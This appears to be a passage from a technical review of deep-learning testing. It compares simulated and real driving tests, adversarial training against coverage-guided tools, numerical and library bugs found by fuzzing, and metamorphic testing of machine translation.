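The researchers reran the harder course with the modular system, this time giving its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then had no failures in simulation or in reality, so the earlier real-world failures came from errors in detecting obstacles. The simulated sensors were too perfect to show this problem. The simulated car also turned left more tightly than the real one, with a radius of about 1 metre compared with 1.8 metres, but this mattered less than the difference in sensor data.

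The samples are small. If simulation and reality had the same failure rate, a split as uneven as five of five against none would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The chance is about 8% for four of eight against none, and 10% for three of three against none. The false alarms are therefore well established for this network and course, but the two sets of missed failures are less certain. The tests also used small cars indoors, so they don't measure how often simulated failures would also happen with full-sized cars in traffic.

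Researchers still have no general estimate of that rate. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark of unusual driving situations in the simulator CARLA, pairs each altered route with an ordinary one at the same place and with the same traffic. Comparing the two shows whether the change itself affected the driving. The benchmark's developers do not claim that the results apply directly to real roads.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving tests. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or how well systems recognised objects, but only eight reported how often a system passed, failed or handed back control. More realistic images do not guarantee that a simulated test will give the same result as a real one, because a small difference in timing can decide whether a car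 brakes soon enough. The reviewers call for collections of matched simulated and physical tests that count both the failures each kind of test misses and those it wrongly reports.

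## Does adversarial training remove the failures the tools find?

Driving tests can show which failures matter on the road, but not whether a failure has the same cause as an adversarial example. Retraining can help check this, because if two sets of failures share a cause, training a network against one set should also reduce the other.

Suppose a network mislabels 100 images from a testing tool and 100 from a gradient attack, and adversarial training cuts the attack's failures to 40. If the tool's failures also fall to about 40, both sets probably come from the same weakness. If 95 of the tool's failures remain, the training has fixed a different weakness from the one the tool exposed.

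The result is informative only if adversarial training makes the network more resistant to the attack used in training, since otherwise there is no improvement to transfer to the tool's failures. Retraining a second copy of the network on the tool's own images also helps, by showing how far those failures can be reduced.

### Retraining eight networks

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) ran this experiment on eight image classifiers in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*. They used DeepHunter, which applies coverage-guided random transformations, as the testing tool and projected gradient descent (PGD) as the attack.

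They first compared how often each method caused a wrong answer, using 1,000 images per method and network:

| Networks | DeepHunter | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Three for MNIST digits | 84–93% | 100% |
| VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 88.7% |
| ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 99.8% |
| Three for SVHN house numbers | 62–92% | 99.9–100% |

PGD did better on seven of the eight networks, and with smaller changes. On the house numbers, the largest change to any pixel averaged about 0.7 for DeepHunter and 0.031, or eight of 256 levels, for PGD. Much of DeepHunter's change comes from moving the picture's contents, which can turn a dark pixel bright without altering what the picture shows. Yan and colleagues also report that PGD's changes were up to 100 times smaller, but that figure comes from CIFAR-10, where DeepHunter's average is above 3. No pixel can change by more than 1 on a scale from 0 to 1,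 so the comparison probably mixes two scales.

Coverage was not necessary for these failures. When Yan and colleagues limited how much the attack could affect coverage, it still succeeded almost every time.

They then retrained each network in two separate ways. One copy learned from the original training data mixed with images from coverage-guided tools, and another underwent adversarial training with PGD. The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with the original network:

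| Networks | Retrained on | Unaltered images | DeepHunter images | PGD images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (three) | Tool images | −0.3 to +0.1 | +1.1 to +2.4 | 0 |
| MNIST (three) | PGD images | −2.0 to −1.1 | +0.2 to +3.4 | +9.6 to +30.3 |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-20 only) | Tool images | −16.4 | +1.4 | +0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (both) | PGD images | −5.0 | −1.7 to −1.4 | +36.6 to +39.7 |
| SVHN (three) | Tool images | +1.7 to +4.3 | +5.1 to +6.9 | 0 to +1.1 |
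| SVHN (three) | PGD images | −6.1 to −3.9 | −5.2 to −4.8 | +44.6 to +50.6 |

The table leaves out VGG-16 retrained on tool images, because that training failed and the network ended up guessing.

Yan and colleagues conclude that each kind of retraining protects a network only against its own kind of change. The results on house-number images support this best. Retraining on images generated by the tools raised accuracy on DeepHunter's images by at least five points, so the network could learn to handle them. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on DeepHunter's images by about five points, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by a similar amount, so it probably made these networks slightly worse in general rather than especially vulnerable to DeepHunter.

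The results for digits are less clear. For LeNet-1, the smallest of the three networks, adversarial training cut the error rate on DeepHunter's images from 12.1% to 8.7%, a reduction of 28%. Retraining on tool images reduced it by less. Against PGD itself, adversarial training cut LeNet-1's error rate from 100% to 80.8%, a smaller relative reduction than on the tool's images. The other two digit networks improved by only 9% and 2% on DeepHunter's images, so the LeNet-1 result may be specific to that network, but it does not fit a strict separation between the two kinds of failure.

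In the first comparison, the digit networks got at least 84% of DeepHunter's images wrong. In the retraining comparison, the same networks got about 88% of DeepHunter's images right before any retraining, so most of the images in that second set must not have been failures. The results therefore show how accuracy changed on images like DeepHunter's, but not how many of the original failures disappeared.

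### Changes that gradients do not produce

The simplest explanation for the lack of transfer is that DeepHunter makes changes that PGD never makes. PGD makes small adjustments to the brightness of individual pixels, whereas DeepHunter can also rotate or shift the whole picture. Adversarial training with PGD alone therefore doesn't train the network on tilted digits.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication by another team, tested this explanation. The team added a larger network and higher-resolution images, and again found coverage-driven methods less effective than gradient attacks. They then split DeepHunter's image changes into differentiable and non-differentiable ones. A change is differentiable if the pixels vary smoothly with its setting, as they do with brightness, so a gradient can guide the choice of setting.

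Adversarial training did not remove the failures that DeepHunter found using differentiable changes alone. Rotations and other changes that PGD can't make may help explain why failures remain after adversarial training, but they can't be the whole reason.

The size of the changes could also explain why failures remain after adversarial training. Even a differentiable change can be much larger than any used in that training. In Yan and colleagues' study, DeepHunter could change pixel values by up to 51 levels, while PGD's changes on CIFAR-10 and SVHN averaged about eight. A network that has learned to tolerate eight levels may fail at 51 because of the same underlying weakness. The replication gives size limits for the gradient attacks but not for DeepHunter's changes, so it does not rule out this explanation.

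Yan and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Adversarial training raised accuracy on DeepHunter's images only for MNIST, where PGD's changes averaged 0.3, more than DeepHunter's limit of 0.2. But digits differ from photographs in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive. A clearer test would set the same limit on the size of both methods' changes.

The replication also reports its retraining results only as p-values, which give the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the retraining had no effect. P-values don't measure how many failures remained, so the replication supports the direction of Yan and colleagues' result more than its size.

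### The link between adversarial examples and errors in noise

Some failures under ordinary conditions seem to share a cause with adversarial examples. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that we should expect adversarial examples in a network that makes errors on inputs with random noise.

Their argument starts with a linear classifier, whose boundary between two classes is flat. Take an image that it labels correctly, at distance d from the boundary. Now add Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel value by a separate random amount with standard deviation σ. Most of the noise moves the image parallel to the boundary and has no effect on the label. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a single random number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image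 has, and the classifier makes an error when it exceeds d. The error rate μ therefore determines the distance:

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard normal random number falls below with probability μ. For an error rate μ of 1%, it is about −2.33.

With σ at 0.1, the nearest error is then 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23 from the original image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so a typical noisy copy lies 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54 away. A classifier that gets only one noisy copy in a hundred wrong therefore has an error more than 20 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is, and an attacker finds it by moving the image straight towards the boundary.

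Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula describes them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network's error rate was 1%, and used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance to the error PGD found was close to the formula's prediction. In one example, an ImageNet network classified one in a thousand noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts a "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could target any wrong class found an error much closer, at 0.024.

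If errors under attack and errors in noise are linked, adversarial training should also reduce errors in noise. It did for CIFAR-10, and it also helped with blur. Training on noisy images gave some resistance to attacks, though less than adversarial training did. The exception was an adversarially trained MNIST network, which resisted small deliberate changes but was no better in noise. Ford and colleagues say its decision boundary does not behave like a flat one.

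Random noise is one of the changes DeepHunter makes to inputs, and the only one TensorFuzz made. The failures it causes matter for ordinary reliability, but they are weak evidence of a new kind of defect, because the same weakness produces adversarial examples.

The link does not extend to every ordinary mistake. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) studied a visual task with a known true boundary between the classes. With training that approximated unlimited data, mistakes on ordinary test images tended to lie close to that boundary, where people also find the images difficult. Adversarial examples appeared almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When the researchers allowed only adversarial examples that could occur in the task itself, the number of adversarial examples fell by 90%, and those that remained resembled the ordinary mistakes. Errors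 on noisy pictures and errors on difficult clean pictures can therefore have different causes.

### Why fog and contrast behave differently

Ford and colleagues also found that adversarial training made a network worse at handling some natural changes to images. On CIFAR-10 pictures with the most severe loss of contrast, the ordinary network was right 85.7% of the time and the adversarially trained one 55.3%. Severe fog had a similar effect.

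Training on random noise produced the same kind of trade-off. These are the accuracies of an ImageNet classifier, Inception v3, averaged over five levels of severity:

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Training on noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Defocus blur | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| Brightness | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains the difference by the frequencies in a picture. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the picture and form broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next and form edges and fine texture. Noise contains a large share of high frequencies, and blur removes them. Fog and reduced contrast mostly affect low frequencies.

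According to Yin and colleagues, adversarial training makes a network ignore fine detail and rely more on broad patterns. This helps when noise or blur spoils the detail, but it leaves the network with less usable information when fog or low contrast weakens the broad patterns.

One experiment added noise of equal strength but different frequencies to CIFAR-10 images. When the noise was confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of either the adversarially trained network or a network trained on noise. With high-frequency noise, the other two networks did far better than the ordinary one.

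Another experiment left out adversarial training and instead filtered high frequencies out of every picture before it reached the network. Accuracy rose for noise and blur and fell for fog and contrast, as the explanation predicts. This is good evidence that relying on low frequencies can cause the trade-off by itself.

Frequency does not explain everything, however. Yin and colleagues expected that training a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog would help it cope with fog. The network did better on low-frequency noise, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog dropped from 74.3% to 46.3%. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) attributes such losses to random low-frequency changes, which destroy the normal structure of a picture. Fog, by contrast, fades a scene in an orderly way.

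These findings suggest another explanation for Yan and colleagues' results. DeepHunter's changes to pixel values include noise and blur, which adversarial training should make easier for a model to handle, and contrast, which it should make harder. These effects could largely cancel out in an average over all the changes, so the average can't show that adversarial training had no effect on any of DeepHunter's failures. Showing that would require separate results for each kind of change.

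### New to the network, known to researchers

Despite these gaps, many of DeepHunter's failures are probably not adversarial examples in the usual sense. Most of them remained after training against small pixel changes, and the replication found the same with a restricted set of changes. Dunn and colleagues' transfer test on generated scenes also supports this conclusion. Li and colleagues' criticism that the tools find adversarial examples is therefore too broad if it includes DeepHunter, though it fits DLFuzz well.

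A failure that survives adversarial training may already be known to researchers. The training also left networks vulnerable to fog and low contrast. Dodge and Karam's study and DeepTest had together already covered every kind of change DeepHunter uses. DeepHunter's contribution was to combine these changes automatically, but neither retraining study tested whether the combinations exposed a weakness that the separate changes did not.

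These experiments date from 2019 to 2022. Newer models may have different weaknesses, so researchers would have to measure transfer again.

The distinction also affects how testers judge their own repairs. In *RobOT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe the aim of deep-learning testing as finding "adversarial examples (a.k.a. bugs)". Their tool generates such examples, retrains the network on them, and repeats until the network reaches a required accuracy against gradient attacks. Wang and colleagues report large gains by that measure. Yan and colleagues' evidence indicates that a network could meet the requirement and still fail on many of DeepHunter's pictures. Ford and colleagues' results suggest that it might even do worse than before in fog or low contrast. A developer who needs the network to work outdoors should therefore test those conditions separately after retraining.

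## Did the tools find defects in software, data and compressed models?

Some failures start outside the weights that retraining changes. The program that runs the network may contain a bug, a developer may have stored the weights with too little precision, or people may have mislabelled the training data. Li and colleagues' criticism concerned wrong answers from image classifiers, so it does not automatically apply to these defects.

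### A search for numerical errors

Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, built a tool that looks for violations of a stated property. The user writes down something that should always hold, for example that every output is an ordinary number, and supplies some seeds. The tool then repeats these steps:

1. It picks an image from its collection, which at first contains only the seeds. It favours recent additions, so an image added one unit of time later is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked.
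2. It adds random noise and keeps every pixel within the normal range of values.
3. It runs the network on the new image and saves the image as a failure if the property does not hold.
4. It records the outputs of a chosen layer, often the last one, as a list of numbers called an activation vector. If the nearest earlier vector is more than a distance L away, the image counts as new coverage and joins the collection.

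Suppose the layer has two neurons, L is 1, and the tool has already recorded the vectors (2, 1) and (5, 5). An image that gives (2.3, 1.4) is only 0.5 away from the first vector, so the tool discards it. An image that gives (2, 3) is 2 away from its nearest neighbour, so the tool keeps it. With neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.5, the tool would discard both images because both neurons have already exceeded the threshold. The distance measure accounts for the combination of neuron values, but the user has to choose L and the layer by trial and error.

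The first experiment looked for NaN, short for "not a number", which a computer returns when a calculation has no defined result. Classifiers usually turn a score s into a confidence by calculating eˢ and dividing it by the sum of eˢ for all classes. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, e⁸⁹ is too large to store, so the program records infinity, and infinity divided by infinity is NaN. Careful programmers avoid this by first subtracting the highest score from every score, which leaves the confidences unchanged.

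Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with a loss function they had deliberately written badly. The classifier reached 98% accuracy, and no MNIST image caused a numerical error. Each of TensorFuzz's ten runs found an image that caused one. A random search that tried 100,000 samples from each of ten starting points found none.

This is better evidence for coverage guidance than DeepXplore or DeepTest provided, but it may not isolate the effect of the coverage measure. TensorFuzz keeps altered images and alters them again, so its changes can build up over many rounds. If the random search altered only the original seeds, it could not move as far from them. A random search that also built on its own results would show how much the coverage measure contributed.

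Gradients give little direct help in finding this failure because no formula measures how far an ordinary output is from NaN. A tester could follow the gradient that raises the highest score, but only after suspecting the overflow. The tester can recognize the failure without a label, and it can occur without an attacker. A digit covered in noise is an unlikely input, but a program should not return NaN for any picture of the right size and format, including one from a faulty camera.

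The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers planted the bug. A later version of the work, *TensorFuzz* (Odena, Olsson and colleagues, 2019), reports broken loss functions in popular GitHub repositories. Those bugs matter because training depends on the loss, and a single NaN can spread into the weights and ruin the network.

The 2018 study also tested a small language model that wrote in the style of Shakespeare, one character at a time. Over 24 hours, TensorFuzz found opening text that made the model produce six of ten forbidden words, while random search made it produce only one. Both methods made the model repeat itself.

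### Disagreement after compression

Developers often quantize a network, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits so that it runs faster or fits on a phone. Odena and Goodfellow trained another digit classifier with 32-bit numbers, this time without a planted bug, and then reduced all its weights and neuron outputs to 16 bits. The two versions gave the same answer for all 10,000 MNIST test images.

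TensorFuzz then searched around individual test images, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.4. It found a disagreement for 70% of the images it tried. Random search made the same number of changes and found none.

The two versions can differ because of rounding. If the 32-bit network scores a noisy digit 5.001 for "4" and 5.000 for "9", rounding can easily reverse the order of the two scores, because neighbouring 16-bit numbers in this range are about 0.004 apart.

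A compressed copy of a network should do what the original does, so any disagreement between them is a defect, whichever answer is correct. Determining the correct answer is therefore less of a problem here than in DeepXplore's comparisons, where networks with different designs may reasonably disagree. The defect results from the developer's decision to compress the network, so it exists without an attacker.

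The inputs are harder to defend as realistic. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.4 is 102 of 256 levels, over 25 times the four-level bound common for adversarial examples. Odena and Goodfellow argue that nearly all such images still clearly show the original digit, and that the errors could have occurred in use. The digits may well be readable, but a camera is very unlikely to produce the particular noise that the search selected.

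The clean test images are a better guide to everyday risk. The two copies of the network agreed on all 10,000, so the true rate of disagreement on similar images is probably below 0.03%. The images that TensorFuzz found must also lie near the edge of a class, where the original network was close to changing its answer. This makes them similar to adversarial examples, although the difference between the two copies is a separate defect. Stronger compression could cause more disagreements on ordinary images, but this experiment tested only compression to 16 bits.

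### One network on two libraries

Developers usually rely on a library such as TensorFlow or PyTorch for a network's arithmetic. The library contains functions for each type of layer, and an error in one of them can make a good network give wrong answers.

Ordinary software testing works well on libraries. Four months before the DeepXplore preprint, the blog post *Finding Bugs in TensorFlow with LibFuzzer* (January 2017) recommended fuzzing as a normal part of software development. LibFuzzer is a standard tool that tracks which parts of a program's code each test runs.

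Pei and colleagues argued that code coverage was useless for neural networks because ten random inputs were enough to run every line of the code they measured, but they measured only the short Python code for training and testing each network. The library that this code calls has many more branches, and most of them depend on the size and type of the data, not on what a picture shows. A tester can therefore reach new library code by changing the shape of an input, while changing the pixels of a photograph will usually run the same lines again.

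*CRADLE* (Pham, Lutellier and colleagues, 2019) tested deep-learning libraries by running the same trained network on more than one of them and comparing the outputs. It used Keras, a programming interface that could run a network on TensorFlow, Theano or CNTK. The researchers tested 30 networks, each with its ordinary validation data. Because the weights were identical across libraries, the outputs should have matched apart from tiny rounding differences.

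To ignore such differences in classifiers, the tool, also called CRADLE, scores each result by the rank of the correct label:

score = 2^(5 − rank) if the correct label is in the top five, and 0 otherwise

In one example, a network running on TensorFlow correctly labelled a photograph "petri dish", for a score of 16. On CNTK, the same network labelled it "analog clock" and did not include "petri dish" in its top five, so the score was 0. The difference of 16 is the largest possible. Pham and colleagues set the threshold at 8, so a label that moves from third to fourth place, a difference of 2, does not count.

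The petri dish example exposed a misplaced bracket in CNTK's code for batch normalization, which rescales a neuron's output using its mean and variance, plus a small constant ε that prevents division by zero. The correct formula divides by √(variance + ε), but CNTK divided by √(variance) + ε. If ε is 0.001 and the variance is 1, the two results differ by about 0.05%. If the variance is 0.0001, CNTK's result is about three times the correct one.

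This bug made one network classify 580 of 5,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs inconsistently. The bug might not show up in accuracy at all. A dog-breed classifier with the same bug was right 29.9% of the time on both TensorFlow and CNTK, because the two versions made equal numbers of mistakes on different pictures.

CRADLE also helps to locate a bug. It compares the two runs layer by layer and calculates how quickly the difference grows:

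R = (difference after the layer − largest difference before it) / (largest difference before it + 10⁻⁷)

If the difference rises from 0.0001 to 0.2 in one layer, R is about 2,000, and a developer should check that layer first. This can save a lot of work, because one affected run called library functions 781 times.

CRADLE found 12 bugs. Seven produced inconsistent answers and five caused crashes, and Keras's own tests had caught none of them. However, Pham and colleagues ran the tool on 15 versions of Keras, including old ones, and only three bugs were previously unknown. Developers had fixed nine of the 12 and confirmed two more by publication.

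These are real defects that affect ordinary photographs with no attacker involved, so they go beyond adversarial examples. They do not answer Li and colleagues' objection, though, because CRADLE tests the library that runs the network and does not generate images or use neuron coverage. Pham and colleagues contrast their work with tools such as DeepXplore, which assume that the library is correct.

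### Library testing in 2026

CRADLE could test only the library functions that existing networks used, and only while a trained network was producing outputs. *Muffin* (2022) introduced a tool that generates new network designs and also tests the training phase. Newer tools often call individual library functions directly with generated data, without using a network.

Invalid inputs are again a problem when tools generate data. PyTorch's function for multiplying batches of matrices needs two three-dimensional arrays. If a tool supplies arrays of sizes 10 × 3 × 4 and 10 × 4, the function correctly rejects them and the test reveals nothing. Molina, Naziri and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Deep Learning Library Testing with Machine Learning* that only about 29% of the inputs from one leading tool were valid. They trained classifiers to predict from the arrays' shapes which inputs a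 function would accept, and filtering with these raised the valid share to about 61%.

The filter also discards some useful tests. For one TensorFlow function, the tool produced 235 valid inputs from 5,000 attempts in 32 seconds without the filter, and 143 in 10 seconds with it. The filter roughly doubled the number of valid inputs produced per second but lost about two-fifths of the total.

A library can reject invalid inputs itself, unlike an image classifier, so testers don't have to ask people whether an input is valid. This assumes that the library's checks are correct, as Molina and colleagues acknowledge.

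Three other papers from early 2026 show that testers are still finding many bugs:

| Work | Libraries | Bugs reported |
|---|---|---|
| *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (2026) | PyTorch, TensorFlow | 26, of which developers confirmed 18 |
| *GPU-Fuzz* (2026) | PyTorch, TensorFlow, PaddlePaddle | 13, mostly silent memory errors |
| *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) | PyTorch, TensorFlow, MindSpore | 79, of which 31 were silent and 48 caused crashes |

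A silent bug gives a wrong result without a crash or warning. Testers usually look for one by running the same function on a CPU and a GPU and comparing the results, but rounding differences can look like bugs. Developers rejected one bug report in *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* because the CPU and GPU used different numerical libraries and small differences were normal.

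According to *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, the comparison also could not detect 96% of the silent bugs found in PyTorch, and 74% of those bugs had been there for more than three years. A likely reason it misses them is that both versions follow the same mistaken design.

The study used a language model to transfer patterns from known bugs to other functions, with a specific check for each. Twelve of its 79 bugs received entries in a public catalogue of security weaknesses, so some may interest attackers as well as ordinary users. PyTorch and TensorFlow run much larger networks than the digit classifiers of 2017, so these findings are more relevant to current systems than most of the early failure counts.

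### Mislabelled digits

Pei and colleagues also used DeepXplore to look for errors in training data. They trained two copies of a digit-recognition network, one on the correct MNIST data and the other on a version in which 30% of the nines were labeled "1". MNIST contains about 6,000 training images of each digit, so roughly 1,800 labels were wrong.

DeepXplore generated images that a network trained on correct labels classified as 9 and a network trained on some wrong labels classified as 1. The researchers then marked the training pictures most similar to these images as mislabelled. This identified 95.6% of the wrong labels and missed about 80.

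The result shows that disagreement between networks can point to a fault in the data, but not that finding the fault requires DeepXplore. The method requires a second network trained on clean data. A tester with that data can compare the labels directly. A tester with only the network can run it on every training image labelled "1" and look for those it classifies as 9. The network was about 99% accurate on test images, so this should find nearly all the wrong labels without generating any images.

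The 95.6% figure also doesn't count correctly labelled pictures that the search marked by mistake, so a method that marked every picture would score 100%. The experiment covers one simple kind of error, in which many examples of one digit all receive the same wrong label. Scattered errors would probably be harder to find.

### Malware that passes as harmless

DeepXplore's malware results fit the critics' description much better. The tool added entries to one malicious Android app, including a Bluetooth feature and two software components, and a network then classified the app as harmless. For PDF files, it changed counts and sizes. One malicious file was classified as harmless after the tool raised the file's count of actions from 0 to 21 and its size value from 1 to 34.

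Researchers already knew about this kind of failure. Pei and colleagues took the designs of their three Android networks from Grosse and colleagues' 2016 study of adversarial attacks on malware classifiers. For PDF files, they restricted which features the tool could change, following rules from earlier work by Šrndić and colleagues. DeepXplore's contribution was to search with several networks at once.

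The tool changes only a list of measurements, so an attacker would still have to build a working file with those measurements. These failures are useful for security testing, but they differ from adversarial examples only in the size of the change.

### Ordinary sentences in translation services

The oracle problem takes a different form in translation, because one sentence can have many correct translations. *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* (He, Meister and Su, 2019) gets around this with a metamorphic relation. If one word in a sentence is replaced with a similar word, the translation should keep the same grammatical structure.

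Their tool replaces one noun or adjective at a time, using a language model to suggest words that fit the context. It sends the original and altered sentences to the translation service, then uses a parser to identify the grammatical relations in each translation. If the translation of an altered sentence differs too much in structure from the translation of the original, the tool reports both.

For example, Google Translate correctly translated "I live on campus with smart people" into Chinese. When "tall" replaced "smart", the Chinese sentence meant that the speaker lived on campus and was tall. The mistake is obvious to a person, and the tool detected it because the structure of the translation had changed.

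He and colleagues took 200 sentences from CNN articles about politics and business and translated them from English into Chinese with two services. They checked each report by hand, looking at the original sentence and the altered sentence whose translation differed most:

| | Google Translate | Bing Microsoft Translator |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 92 | 100 |
| Reports containing a real error | 64 | 70 |
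| Errors in translations of the original sentences | 55 | 60 |
| Further errors found only in the altered sentences | 45 | 32 |

For both services, more of the errors found were in translations of unaltered news sentences than of altered ones. The altered sentences helped reveal the errors in the unaltered ones, but users could have encountered those errors without changing the text. In one sentence, altered by a single word, Bing left "to Congress" out of "lying to Congress", so the translation described dishonesty rather than a crime.

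About 30% of the reports were false alarms. Raising the threshold for a structural difference increased accuracy for Bing to about 86%, but the tool then reported fewer errors. The researchers made the judgements themselves, which is a weaker check than using outside assessors, as Riccio and Tonella did.

He and colleagues also did not report how many errors a bilingual reader would have found in an equal number of randomly chosen translations. If the services made mistakes in half of all sentences, the tool's 70% would be only a modest improvement. Comparing the translations as plain text, without a parser, gave 55% for Google and 59% for Bing, so the grammatical analysis helped.

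Li and colleagues' explanation does not fit these results, because the tool did not search for harmful changes and many of the errors needed no change. The results do not affect their objection to neuron coverage, since He and colleagues had no access to the networks inside the services. The errors date from 2019, and He and colleagues noticed that the services had corrected some of them after the results became public.
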